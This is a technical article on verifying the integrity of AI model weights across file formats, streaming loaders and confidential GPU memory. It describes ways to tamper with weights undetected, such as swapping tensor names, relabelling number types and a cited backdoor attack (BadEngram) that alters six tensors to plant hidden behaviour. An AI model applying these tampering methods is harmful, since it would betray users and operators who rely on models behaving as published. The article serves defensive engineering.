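The safetensors specification has no digest field. The library checks that each tensor's type, shape and byte range agree, but it does not check the weight values, so a file with a flipped bit in one weight loads normally. The format is still under development. Hugging Face gave it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The package page by Patry, Georges and De Kok (2026) lists version 0.8.0 from June and a release candidate for 0.9.0 from September, but doesn't mention digests.

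A publisher could add digests without changing the format, because the header has an optional `__metadata__` entry for free-form text. Ordinary loaders would ignore the digests. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this entry to hold a signature over the header and an authentication tag for each encrypted tensor. A tag is a short value that only someone with the encryption key can compute, so nobody else can change the data and produce a matching tag. CryptoTensors is also available as a software package, separate from safetensors.

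### Tensorizer and llama.cpp

The cloud company CoreWeave has its own format, Tensorizer, which stores both CRC-32 and SHA-256 hashes for each tensor in the same file as the weights. CoreWeave added hash verification in August 2023, according to its *Changelog*, and users have to turn it on with the `verify_hash` option. The loader then hashes each tensor as it reads it. In vLLM, which can load Tensorizer files, the option is also off by default, and a mismatch stops the load with an error.

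The only speed information in the changelog is that the check became "much, much faster" in October 2023. The version released then also gave the loader eight buffers by default when the check is on, instead of one or two. The processing power the check needs depends mainly on how fast the data arrives. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) reports about 5 GB/s for the fastest loads from local files. At 1.6 GB/s per core, SHA-256 would need just over three cores to keep up. For loads over HTTP, at about 1 GB/s, one core would be enough.

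A second function, `verify_module`, compares a model already in memory with its file. This could catch a tensor that the loader damaged after checking it, provided the server hadn't rearranged the weights.

Tensorizer's hashes work well against accidental damage, but an attacker who can rewrite the file can replace them along with the weights.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, keeps the digests in a separate file. Its tool, which llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* describes, reads models in the GGUF format and writes a list with one line per tensor and one line for the whole model. The default is the fast 64-bit xxHash, which is meant for developers' automated tests, and users who care about security can choose SHA-256. The tool ignores the descriptive fields at the start of a GGUF file, so a publisher can correct a model's description without changing any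 digests. These fields can also contain the chat template, however, and the tool would miss a malicious change to it.

llama.cpp's tool runs separately from the server, which leaves a gap between check and use. A check inside the loader, like Tensorizer's, can avoid it.

### What separate digests make possible

Suppose ten servers each hold about a tenth of Kimi K2's weights. With per-tensor digests, a server hashes only the 55 GB it loads, which takes one core about 35 seconds instead of nearly six minutes for all 554 GB. With whole-file digests, it might still have to hash all 554 GB, because the tensors it needs could be spread over every file.

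Per-tensor digests also stay the same when someone repackages the model, because the tensors themselves don't change. Splitting the weights into 5 GB files instead of 17 GB ones, for example, changes every file digest but no tensor digest. Converting the weights to another precision does change the tensors, so a quantized model needs a new list of digests.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, often leaves much of a model unchanged. Qwen3-32B has 707 tensors, 11 in each of its 64 layers and three outside them. If a company retrains only the last four layers, at most 44 digests change. Anyone with the original list of digests can confirm that the other 663 tensors are unchanged from Alibaba's release. Comparing the digests also shows which tensors to inspect, though not what their new weights do.

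A mismatch also identifies the damaged tensor, so an operator can download a few megabytes again instead of the whole file. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an attack that plants a hidden behavior in models that look up part of their knowledge in a large table. The attack alters six tensors that control how the model uses what it finds in the table. It leaves the table itself unchanged, so a digest of the table alone would not detect the attack. In a test on a full-size model, a check against a signed list accepted the original and rejected the altered version, naming exactly those six tensors.

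### Two exchanged tensors

The two Qwen matrices in the example have the same type and shape. The first helps determine which earlier words the model attends to, and the second determines what information it takes from them. If an attacker swaps their names in the header and leaves the data alone, the model loads without an error because both matrices have the expected shape, but one of its layers uses each matrix in place of the other.

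A checker that hashes only the data, in file order, gets the same 707 digests as before, so a hash of the list of digests doesn't change either. The whole-model digest in llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* has this weakness, because it covers each tensor's bytes in turn but not the names, types or shapes. The per-tensor lines do reveal the exchange, because the program looks up each expected digest by the tensor's name.

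Names alone are not enough, though. The attacker can leave them as they are and change "BF16" to "F16", which splits its 16 bits differently between range and precision. The data keeps its length and digest, but the bits now represent different numbers. The bits for 1.0 in BF16 mean 1.875 in F16, and those for 0.01 mean about 1.04. Many loaders would accept the file, because they routinely convert between number types. Each changed entry shortens the header by one character, but the format allows spaces at the end of the header, so the file size can stay the same.

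A changed shape is more likely to be caught, because most servers work out the expected shapes from the configuration file and reject a tensor that doesn't match. This protection depends on the configuration file being genuine, so the integrity check has to cover that file too.

An attacker who can only rename or relabel existing tensors will usually just break the model. Smaller changes could be harder to notice. Swapping two neighboring layers, for example, might make the answers somewhat worse but still coherent, and an engineer looking for the cause would find every digest correct.

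Per-tensor checks can also overlook missing tensors. llama.cpp's tool looks up each tensor in the file on the list, so it doesn't notice when a listed tensor is missing from the file. If the file contains a tensor that isn't on the list, the tool labels it "Not Found" but doesn't count it as a mismatch. The whole-model digest would normally expose both problems, so the per-tensor results are not enough on their own.

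Developers of other formats have met the same problem. *Some thoughts on checksumming here* quotes a 2019 discussion of Zarr, a format for large scientific arrays, which notes that a checksum stored inside each chunk doesn't reveal that two chunks have been swapped. Tensorizer can encrypt weights in chunks of up to 2 MiB, each with its own authentication tag. But CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that the encryption doesn't authenticate names, types, shapes or the stored hashes, and doesn't prevent someone from reordering chunks or cutting some off.

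The zTensor format has an optional digest for each stored component of a tensor. According to Pie Project's *File Format Specification*, the digest covers only the bytes on disk, after any compression. It therefore doesn't detect a change to the tensor's recorded number type, and it differs if the same weights are compressed differently. Tensogram, a format from the European weather-forecasting center ECMWF, hashes each tensor's data together with its description. That would catch a changed type, but the hash is a 64-bit version of xxHash, which an attacker can defeat.

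### A signed record for every tensor

A safe design hashes everything that affects how the server interprets a tensor. The record for the first Qwen matrix could contain these fields, in this order.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Marker | 0, which identifies a tensor record |
| Name | Length 16, then `layers.10.k_proj` |
| Number type | Length 4, then `BF16` |
| Shape | 2 dimensions: 1,024 and 5,120 |
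| Data length | 10,485,760 bytes |
| Data digest | 32 bytes, from SHA-256 |

The lengths and the number of dimensions prevent two different records from producing the same bytes. If the publisher wrote the dimensions one after another as text, the shapes 1 × 12 and 11 × 2 would both become "112". Fixed-size integers avoid this.

The publisher hashes each record, sorts the results by tensor name and builds a Merkle tree over them, with marker 1 in front of every inner node. If *M* is the root of that tree, *n* the number of tensors and *H* the hash function, the root for the whole model is

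*R* = *H*(2 ‖ model name and version ‖ *n* ‖ *M* ‖ *C*),

where ‖ means joining the fields, each with its length where that can vary. *C* is the digest of a similar list for the other files: the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and any code. Each entry in that list holds a file's path, length and digest. The publisher then signs *R*, as with a signed list of whole files, or an operator includes *R* in the launch measurement.

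A loader would use the records as follows.

1. It checks the signature or compares *R* with the attested value, and confirms that the name and version are the ones it expects.
2. It recomputes *R* from the full list of records and the list of other files.
3. It reads the header of each weight file into protected memory and rejects any repeated name. It compares every tensor's type, shape and length with its record.
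4. It reads each tensor it needs into protected memory, hashes it there and passes that same copy on to the GPU.
5. It refuses to start the server if a needed tensor is missing or any comparison has failed.

Step 3 has to reject repeated names because the checker and the loader might use different parsers. If one parser kept the first entry and the other kept the last, the checker could approve one tensor while the loader used another.

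The record deliberately omits which file holds the tensor and where in that file it is stored. If the loader reads from the wrong place, the digest will not match. The publisher can therefore reorganize the files without re-signing anything, and the index that maps tensors to files needs no separate protection.

CryptoTensors comes close to this design. Its signature covers the names, types, shapes and offsets in the header, along with the encrypted tensors' tags, so swapping two encrypted tensors would make the check fail. But users may encrypt only some tensors to save time, and the signature doesn't cover the data in the others because they have no tags. The loader also finds the public key through the header it is about to check, so it needs an independent reason to trust that key.

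The tags protect less well than digests against an untrusted provider. CryptoTensors uses AES-GCM, an encryption method whose tags reliably detect changes only by people who lack the key. Someone who has the key can alter a tensor and adjust 16 of its bytes so that the old tag still matches. A provider needs the key to run the model, so it could change the weights undetected unless the key went only to an attested machine that hid it from the provider.

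Zhu and colleagues found that loading Qwen3-32B in vLLM took 112 seconds with CryptoTensors encryption and 7.6 seconds without it. Little of the added time came from decryption, which took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds spent on one tensor of about 300 MiB. Copying the data between buffers took most of the rest. At that decryption speed, the whole model would take about 12 seconds to decrypt, so a loader with fewer copies could be much faster. The extra header data was negligible, at about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for all 707.

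### How many digests does a model need?

Qwen3-32B uses all its weights for every word, and its tensors average about 93 MB. Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide many layers into separate experts and use only a few for each word. These models have far more tensors. Kimi K2 has 60 layers with 384 experts each and three matrices per expert, or 69,120 expert matrices. A 4-bit version also needs scales, the factors that turn the 4-bit values back into ordinary numbers. If the scales are separate tensors, the model has about 140,000 tensors in total.

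The table compares different units for the 554 GB model, assuming 60 weight files of equal size and using one 7.3 MB expert matrix as the example.

| Unit with its own digest | Number of digests | Storage for digests | Data to hash for one expert matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-byte block | 135 million | 4.36 GB, with the tree | 7.3 MB |
| 1 MiB block | 528,000 | 17 MB | Up to 8.4 MB |
| Tensor | About 140,000 | 4.5 MB | 7.3 MB |
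| File | 60 | 2 KB | 9.2 GB |
| Whole model | 1 | 32 bytes | 554 GB |

Even 140,000 digests need little storage or computation. With names, types and shapes, the records might average 130 bytes each, or 18 MB in total, and one core could hash them all in about a hundredth of a second. A server that needs only one tensor could check it without the full list, using that tensor's record, 18 digests from the Merkle tree, and the few other fields that go into *R*.

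Hashing a file in 1 MiB blocks adds about as much overhead as hashing each tensor, and allows similarly selective loading. Blocks are simpler for a storage system because it doesn't need to parse the file format. But inserting one new tensor can change nearly every block digest, and a mismatch identifies a byte range instead of a tensor.

Tensors vary greatly in size, so the hashing is harder to divide evenly among cores. Kimi K2's table of word vectors takes up about 2.3 GB at 16 bits per number, so one core needs about 1.5 seconds to hash it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with auditing training and inference, describes cutting each tensor into fixed-size chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel and then hashing the list of chunk digests. *Sentry* (2025) uses a Merkle tree within each layer's tensor for the same purpose. A signed record would need to include the chunk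 size, since the digest depends on it.

Chunks also help when a publisher stacks all the experts of a layer into one tensor, as some formats do. Kimi K2 would then have only 180 stacks of expert matrices, each about 2.8 GB. With one digest per stack, a server that holds 38 of the 384 experts would need to read and hash all 384 to check its own. If each expert's matrix is one chunk, the server can hash the 38 it needs and take the other chunk digests from the publisher's list.

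## What becomes of the check when weights are streamed or loaded lazily?

The standard weight loader leaves most of the storage's speed unused. In *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary safetensors loader on a server whose four solid-state drives could together deliver 28 GB/s, and the loader never exceeded 5 GB/s. NVIDIA's *Fast model loading* describes the same problem on shared network storage, where the loader reads in a single stream with small requests.

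Faster loaders read many parts of a model at once, copy some weights to the GPU while still reading others, or bypass the CPU. These methods can interfere with an integrity check because ordinary SHA-256 must process a file's bytes in order, and a hash that runs on the CPU can only process bytes that pass through the CPU's memory.

### Memory mapping

vLLM has several settings for reading safetensors files. By default it memory-maps them, which vLLM calls lazy loading. The "eager" setting reads a whole file into main memory before loading anything from it. The "prefetch" setting reads the files into the page cache first. vLLM does this automatically for files on an NFS network drive if they fit within 90% of the available memory.

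None of these settings accepts an expected digest of the weights. (vLLM's loading configuration has a `compute_hash` function, but it is meant to identify settings that affect the model's computation, and it currently hashes an empty list.) With mapped files, the check therefore has to happen in the kernel, where dm-verity and fs-verity both work. The eager setting would be the easiest place to add a check to vLLM itself, because the whole file is in the program's own memory before the loader uses it. vLLM could then compare the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest with the published one. Prefetching is less suitable because Linux may drop part of the page cache before the loader gets to it.

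A whole-file digest defeats the purpose of lazy loading because the loader must read the entire file before it can verify any tensor. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues, who designed CryptoTensors, point out that encrypting an entire file, including its header, makes lazy loading impossible.

On most servers the mapping is temporary, because the GPU has its own copy of the weights once loading ends. But a GPU that can read the CPU's memory directly can keep using the mapped pages as tensors, as *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes. Linux may then drop pages and reread them from disk at any time. A digest computed at startup doesn't cover those later reads, so the kernel has to check every disk read.

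A lazy check also never examines blocks that nobody reads. A server that uses a mixture-of-experts model in place might not touch a rarely used expert for days. If that expert's blocks are damaged, dm-verity or fs-verity will detect it only when a request first needs them. The server won't use the bad weights, but it will probably fail in the middle of an answer. Reading every block at startup would reveal the damage sooner but give up much of the time that lazy loading saves.

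### Parallel reads into pinned buffers

The library fastsafetensors ignores tensor boundaries while it reads and marks out the individual tensors only after the data has reached GPU memory. In Yoshimura and colleagues' tests, each GPU's process used up to 16 threads, and each thread passed its part of the files through a 160 MB pinned buffer. The library loaded models of 13 to 328 GB between 4.8 and 7.5 times as fast as the standard loader. After a 42-line change to vLLM, startup with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one GPU fell from 16.0 to 6.9 seconds.

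vLLM can also use InstantTensor, which divides the reading among the GPUs' processes and uses direct I/O. According to vLLM's *Loading Model Weights with InstantTensor*, it loads DeepSeek-R1 onto eight H200 GPUs in 15.3 seconds, compared with 160 for the standard loader. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes an earlier system that also overlaps the stages of a load and uses pinned memory. It was 3.6 to 4.7 times as fast as safetensors.

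A loader can hash the weights as they pass through these buffers. (In a confidential virtual machine, it must hash the protected copy.)

Streamed or lazily loaded weights may arrive out of order. One thread may have the tenth gigabyte of a file before another has finished the first. An ordinary SHA-256 digest must be computed from the start of the file to the end, so the loader would have to hold the later bytes in memory until the earlier ones arrived. With a Merkle tree or a list of digests for fixed-size pieces, the loader can check each piece as it arrives.

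The pieces can be larger than the buffer, because a thread that reads a 1 GB piece from front to back can hash it 160 MB at a time and carry SHA-256's 32-byte state from one buffer to the next. The 1 GB shards in OpenSSF's signed lists would work with such a loader if each thread's share started and ended on a shard boundary. But most of a piece would reach the GPU before the loader could check the piece's digest.

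dm-verity works with both fastsafetensors and InstantTensor. fs-verity suits only fastsafetensors, which can use ordinary reads, because it would send InstantTensor's direct reads back through the page cache.

With a fast loader, hashing even a small file can take longer than loading it. ServerlessLLM loaded a 1 GB LoRA adapter in 83.5 milliseconds, but one core would need about 625 milliseconds to hash it with SHA-256. To keep up, the check would have to divide the file among eight cores.

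FlashBoot, the loader by Zhu and colleagues that moves weights as one block, leaves time to hash the weights before the inference server loads them. A separate program reads the weights from disk into pinned memory while the server is still starting, and then marks them as ready. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this read takes about a minute, while the server's own load takes only 2.1 seconds. About nine cores at 1.6 GB/s each could hash all 868 GB during the read. The program would mark the weights as ready only after the digests matched.

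### Streaming from object storage

Many companies keep their models in object storage, a cloud service that delivers files over the network. A server can load a model from there without first saving the files to a local disk. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* explains that the user gives vLLM an address in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage instead of a directory. The streamer, which NVIDIA maintains, reads some tensors into a buffer in CPU memory while it copies others to the GPU.

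In tests published in September 2025, NVIDIA's model streamer loaded a 15 GB Llama 3 model from S3 in 4.9 seconds. Tensorizer took 37 seconds, even with its optional hashing turned off. From a fast network-attached drive, the streamer took 7.5 seconds and the standard loader took 47 seconds. Microsoft (2026) also found that the streamer cut loading time from minutes to seconds.

Neither dm-verity nor fs-verity covers data that a program receives over the network. An encrypted connection protects the data in transit, but not against someone who controls the storage account. The streamer would have to hash the data itself.

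AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* describes how the streamer assigns one thread to each weight file. The thread requests a range of bytes, waits for all of it, and then requests the next. Many files arrive at once, but the bytes of each file arrive in order. Each thread could therefore compute an ordinary SHA-256 digest as it reads, without a hash tree, and compare it with the one Hugging Face publishes.

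AWS cut the time to load a 203 GiB Llama 4 model from 423 seconds to 25 by changing only the streamer's settings. One of the changes would complicate hashing, because it makes the streamer abandon a request that becomes too slow and retry it on a new connection. A thread that had already hashed part of the abandoned reply would compute the wrong digest, so it needs to save its hash state before each request and restore it if the request fails.

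A further speedup could make the ordinary whole-file digest impractical. In an experiment, AWS reached 33 to 39 gigabits per second by requesting all the ranges of a file at once, compared with 6 when it requested them one at a time. AWS is considering how to contribute this finding to the streamer. If the streamer adopts this approach, ranges would arrive out of order, and the loader would need a digest for each one. Developers can choose a range size that suits the digests, since loading times differed by only about 6% between ranges of 256 MiB and 4 GiB.

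The table shows how many cores SHA-256 would need to keep up with these loaders, at 1.6 GB/s per core and rounded up.

| Loader and source of the weights | Model | Measured by | Speed | Cores for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run:ai, network-attached drive | Llama 3 8B | NVIDIA | 2.0 GB/s | 2 |
| Run:ai, S3 | Llama 3 8B | NVIDIA | 3.1 GB/s | 2 |
| Run:ai, S3 with AWS's settings | Llama 4 Scout | AWS | 8.7 GB/s | 6 |
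| fastsafetensors, four local drives | Llama 70B | Yoshimura and colleagues | 25.8 GB/s (peak) | 17 |
| InstantTensor | DeepSeek-R1 | vLLM | 45 GB/s | 29 |

Hashing the network loads takes a manageable amount of compute. At 45 GB/s, hashing would use a substantial part of a server's processor capacity, but only for about 15 seconds.

### GPUDirect Storage

GPUDirect Storage conflicts with CPU hashing by design. According to an older edition of NVIDIA's requirements guide, which explains the conflict most fully, a direct transfer is possible only if no software has to process the data in the CPU's memory. This rules out checksums, compression and encryption on the CPU, but not checksums computed on the GPU. The current edition, *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide*, still lists checksums among the things that can prevent a direct transfer.

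When a direct transfer isn't possible, NVIDIA's software can copy the data through a buffer in CPU memory. If the operator has turned that option off, the read fails.

dm-verity has to hash every block on the CPU, so a server cannot have both its protection and a direct transfer. AMD's *Limitations* makes this explicit for hipFile, AMD's equivalent of GPUDirect Storage. The file system must sit directly on the drive, and any device-mapper layer in between forces hipFile to use ordinary reads. dm-verity is such a layer. Its check would still run, but the load would be slower than the operator expected. An operator might then mount the underlying disk directly to get the speed back, and the server would load weights that nothing had checked.

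Loading without GPUDirect Storage's direct path to the GPU may be only slightly slower. Yoshimura and colleagues measured a peak of 26.4 GB/s with GPUDirect Storage and 25.8 GB/s without it. Most of their improvement came from reading in large blocks. GPUDirect Storage slowed loading when the drives and the GPU were attached to different processors.

Their drives could deliver only 28 GB/s, however, so a faster path could not have helped much. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* claims at least twice the peak bandwidth on some systems where data can pass through a PCIe switch, which connects devices without involving the CPU. The direct path also leaves the CPU free for other work, and Yoshimura and colleagues found that it made loading less sensitive to other jobs on the same machine. But on a newly started server with a few drives and no other work, sending the weights through CPU memory and hashing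 them there seems reasonable.

### Copying from another server's GPU

When demand for a model rises, a new server can copy the weights from the GPUs of a server that is already running. The inference engine SGLang does this through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Zhu and colleagues found that NCCL took 10 to 110 seconds to set up before any weights moved. FlashBoot instead sends the new server a 64-byte handle that lets it map the running server's GPU memory in about 10 milliseconds. Eight new servers could then copy DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 0.3 seconds. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a similar method for NPUs, another kind of AI processor. That method can send the weights to many servers at once.

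No disk or file is involved, so none of the file checks run. The new server copies whatever is in the other server's GPU memory, including any errors introduced since that server loaded the weights. FlashBoot arranges the servers in a chain, and each copies from the one before it, so a fault in the third server's copy would spread to all the servers after it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, all eight copies matched the original byte for byte, but an operator would need to make a similar comparison during every real load.

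The digests of the published files can't be used to check the weights in GPU memory, because the layout there is different. But FlashBoot saves each GPU's share of the weights to disk in advance, in exactly the layout it will have in GPU memory. An operator could hash these saved images to get reference values. Someone would still have to confirm that the images came from the published weights, for example by repeating the conversion. The receiving GPU would also have to hash the loaded weights itself, because they never enter the CPU's memory.

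Alternatively, the new server can verify the old one's attestation before copying anything. It then relies on the old server having checked its weights at load time and kept them intact since.

vLLM has a related option for restarts on a single machine. A separate program keeps the weights in GPU memory, and a restarted server maps them instead of loading them again. The restart reads nothing from disk, so no check of the files takes place. The weights are only as trustworthy as the check that the separate program made when it first loaded them, and as its protection of them since.

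### When to start using the weights

If a loader starts with a trusted list or tree of digests for the pieces of a weight file, it can use each piece as soon as its digest matches. dm-verity and fs-verity enforce this rule for every block. If a piece fails, the loader stops before unverified weights reach the GPU and can fetch only that piece again. At the end, it must also confirm that no piece is missing.

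The other policy is to load everything, hash it along the way, and serve nothing until the final digest matches. This works with a single 32-byte digest per file, and the loader can send data to the GPU without waiting for the check. But the loader detects a failure only at the end, and then has to reread everything the digest covers. The code that blocks serving also has to be part of the attested software.

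A loader that waits for the final digest also handles unverified data. It parses the file headers and allocates memory according to them, so a malicious file could exploit a parser bug before the loader compares the digests. Waiting is useless for pickle files, since code hidden in them could disable the comparison. Safetensors files carry much less risk, and a loader can reduce it further by checking a separate digest of the header before parsing it.

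Hashing may not delay startup if the server has other work to do in the meantime. AWS timed the startup of a 64 GiB Qwen model. With its improved settings, loading took 12 seconds, and PyTorch then spent 53 seconds compiling the model into faster code. One core can hash 64 GiB in about 43 seconds, so it could finish during compilation if the server kept the weights in main memory after copying them to the GPU. On later launches the compiled code is already on disk, and the whole startup takes 16 seconds. Three cores could still finish hashing in that time if they began as soon as the first weights arrived.

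### How INTELLECT-2 handled a mismatch

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that waited for the final digest. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with help from computers around the world that anyone could contribute. These computers, called inference workers, wrote answers with the current model, and central servers used the answers to improve it. Each improvement produced a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, which the workers had to download.

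Prime Intellect split each checkpoint into shards and sent them through relay servers, so a worker could start downloading before the relay had the whole checkpoint. The worker assembled the shards, computed the SHA-256 digest of the result, and compared it with a reference value from the training servers, which the relays distributed along with the checkpoint.

If the digests differed, the worker discarded the whole checkpoint and tried the next one. Downloading the same checkpoint again made little sense because it would probably be out of date by the time the download finished. This rule suits training, where new checkpoints keep arriving. An ordinary model server has no next version to wait for, so it would need to find and replace the damaged part.

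The check protected honest workers, who could be penalized for submitting answers from the wrong weights, but a dishonest worker could ignore the result. Prime Intellect guarded against that with a separate method, in which a trusted computer recalculated part of the model's internal state and compared it with a record from the worker.

Workers could have downloaded shards from one another instead of from the relays. Jaghouar and colleagues note that this would have required a way to verify each shard, since a worker could not trust the others. They decided against it mainly because it added complexity and would have revealed workers' network addresses to one another, exposing them to attacks. They used trusted relays instead. If the reference digest is unsigned, the integrity check also depends on that trust, because a dishonest relay could replace both the digest and the checkpoint.

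### PAL\*M and data that stays on disk

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, deal with a host that can alter the disk while a program is using it. Their system runs in a confidential virtual machine based on Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. It produces attestations about particular operations, such as that a certain model gave a certain answer or was trained on a certain dataset.

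If a dataset fits in protected memory, PAL\*M hashes it once as it loads. Larger datasets stay on disk as memory-mapped files, and the program reads individual records in random order during training. PAL\*M hashes each record when the program reads it, to close the gap between check and use.

To combine these hashes regardless of order, PAL\*M uses a multiset hash. It turns each record *b* into a large number *h*(*b*) and multiplies the numbers together:

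MSH = ∏ *h*(*b*)<sup>*n<sub>b</sub>*</sup>,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of times the program has read the record. The calculation uses remainders after division by a 2,048-bit prime, so the result stays the same size however many records there are. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. PAL\*M adds each record's position to the record before hashing, so the host cannot swap two records unnoticed.

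PAL\*M uses an ordinary hash for model weights. Measuring Llama 3.1 8B, a 15 GB model, took 27 to 28 seconds in most tests, or about 0.55 GB/s. That is a third of the speed assumed here for one server core, and some of the difference may be because the software is written in Python. At the same rate, Kimi K2 would take almost 17 minutes.

The effect on the total time depends on how long the operation itself takes.

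| Operation with Llama 3.1 8B | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, dataset in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| One prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead for common operations as less than 11%. They divide the added time by the total that includes it, which lowers the percentage, but the chat session still comes to 11.4%. Nearly all of the added time is spent on hashing, since producing the attestations takes only about a second. A server that hashed its weights once at startup and reused the result would avoid most of this overhead.

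Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the multiset hash could also cover weights that stay on disk. It would work for reading a model once in large pieces that arrive out of order. Each record took about 2.4 milliseconds to measure, so the method would add little more than a second for Kimi K2 split into 1 GB pieces. Treating each of the model's 140,000 tensors as a record would add more than five minutes, and using 4,096-byte blocks would add nearly four days on one core.

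Even with large pieces, a multiset hash has little advantage over a plain list of digests, which takes up only 18 KB for 554 pieces and shows which piece is wrong. The multiset hash reveals a problem only after the program has used all the data. It is also unsuitable for weights that a GPU reads in place, because the result depends on how many times the program has read each piece. That number is known in advance in training, but in a running server it depends on the users' prompts and on what Linux has dropped from the page cache, so there is no fixed reference value to compare with. A Merkle tree doesn't have this problem, because it checks each read separately against the same root hash.

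## Are the checked bytes the bytes in GPU memory?

The bytes in GPU memory usually differ from the checked bytes, even when nothing has gone wrong, because the inference server may convert, divide and rearrange the weights after the last file check. The driver then copies the result to the GPU. A customer can still learn a good deal about what is in GPU memory, but the evidence depends on all the software and hardware that handled the weights after the check.

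### From main memory to the GPU

On an ordinary server that uses dm-verity without a confidential virtual machine, the kernel checks a 4,096-byte block of a weight file and puts it in the page cache. vLLM uses the file's header to find which tensor the block belongs to and may convert its numbers to another type. It then calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy the tensor. CUDA and the GPU's driver put the data into a transfer buffer and send the GPU a command. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, reads the buffer over the PCIe bus and writes the bytes into GPU memory. The GPU's firmware sets up the copy engines and controls access to the memory.

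After dm-verity checks the data, nothing compares it with a digest again, and an administrator of the host can change it at any point. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host can even read and write GPU memory directly, through an address window on the bus. On such a server, dm-verity protects against a bad disk but not against the administrator.

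On a confidential server, the kernel, vLLM, CUDA and the driver all run inside the virtual machine, out of the host's reach. NVIDIA's GPUs have had a matching confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. In this mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected region that makes up most of the GPU's memory, and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all of an H100's register space from outside, 99.78% of it read as zero. Another 1,042 locations returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them do.

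| Where the weights are | Who can change them on an ordinary server | Who can change them on a confidential server |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache | The kernel and the host's administrator | The virtual machine's kernel |
| Inference server | The server program and anyone with root access | The server program and other privileged software in the virtual machine |
| CUDA and the driver | The same people, and NVIDIA's code | NVIDIA's code inside the virtual machine |
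| Transfer buffer | Any privileged software on the host | The host, but the GPU detects the change |
| Bus | Someone with equipment attached to it | The same person, but the GPU detects the change |
| GPU memory | The host's administrator, GPU firmware and GPU programs | GPU firmware and the virtual machine's own GPU programs |

Confidential mode removes the need to trust the host, but a lot of other software still has to be trusted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the mode does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, a malicious machine image from the model provider, side channels, or physical attacks.

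### Encrypted staging buffers

Like a disk, a GPU cannot normally access a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the weights pass through memory that the host can also access, in a staging buffer that NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.

1. When the driver starts, it agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both derive encryption keys from it. An H100 uses 32 keys for its copy engines alone, with different keys for each engine and each direction.
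2. CUDA encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and puts the result in the staging buffer with an authentication tag.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted piece, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the protected region of GPU memory.

If the host changes one bit in the buffer, the tag no longer matches. The host also cannot resend an old piece, because each channel moves to a new counter value after every message. A provider with the key could forge the tags in CryptoTensors files, but only the virtual machine and the GPU have the keys for these channels.

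Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of this from patents, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and intercepted calls to an encryption library. CUDA is closed source, so they describe their account of how it handles weights as reasoned speculation and rate the security of that path as unknown. Outside that path, they found that some of the bookkeeping for commands between the driver and the GPU is unencrypted, and that a host could alter it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They did not show that this could change any weights.

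After decryption, the weights are in GPU memory. Yin and Wang (2026) point out in *The Serialized Bridge* that the firewall protects this memory but the GPU does not encrypt it. Reading or changing the weights from outside would require opening the GPU's package and probing the memory inside, an attack that Gu and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another design, in which only the GPU can decrypt the weights and the CPU forwards them. They note that the programs on the CPU would not need a protected environment. But those programs could hash only the encrypted file, so any check of the decrypted weights would have to happen on the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the CPU decrypts the weights first, so dm-verity or a checking loader can check them there.

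### What encryption does to loading time

Encrypted copies are much slower than ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Yin and Wang compared copies from main memory to the GPU with confidential mode off and on. (Blackwell is the generation after Hopper.)

| GPU | Measured by | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
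|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | Yin and Wang | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Yin and Wang | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Asad and Grunseid | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

In a separate test, Asad and Grunseid got about 10 GB/s from the B200 in confidential mode, so the speed evidently depends heavily on the setup. They found that only one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, and that adding threads didn't speed up copying. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. Their test used a single CUDA context (a program's working session on the GPU). Yin and Wang found that opening many contexts at once raised the B300's speed to 34 GB/s.

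Software overhead can add far more time than encryption. In confidential mode, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300, although the GPU could have received the 59 GiB of weights in about 6 seconds at 11.3 GB/s. (Tinfoil's 183 GB for the same model presumably includes copies in other formats.) Yin and Wang attribute the slow load to the loader's one-at-a-time processing. Each encrypted copy also takes roughly 330 microseconds to set up, regardless of size, so small copies are especially slow for the amount of data they move. Switching to fastsafetensors cut the load to 36 seconds. Yin and Wang's own loader, which prepares eight contexts in advance and copies through all of them, took 8.4 seconds.

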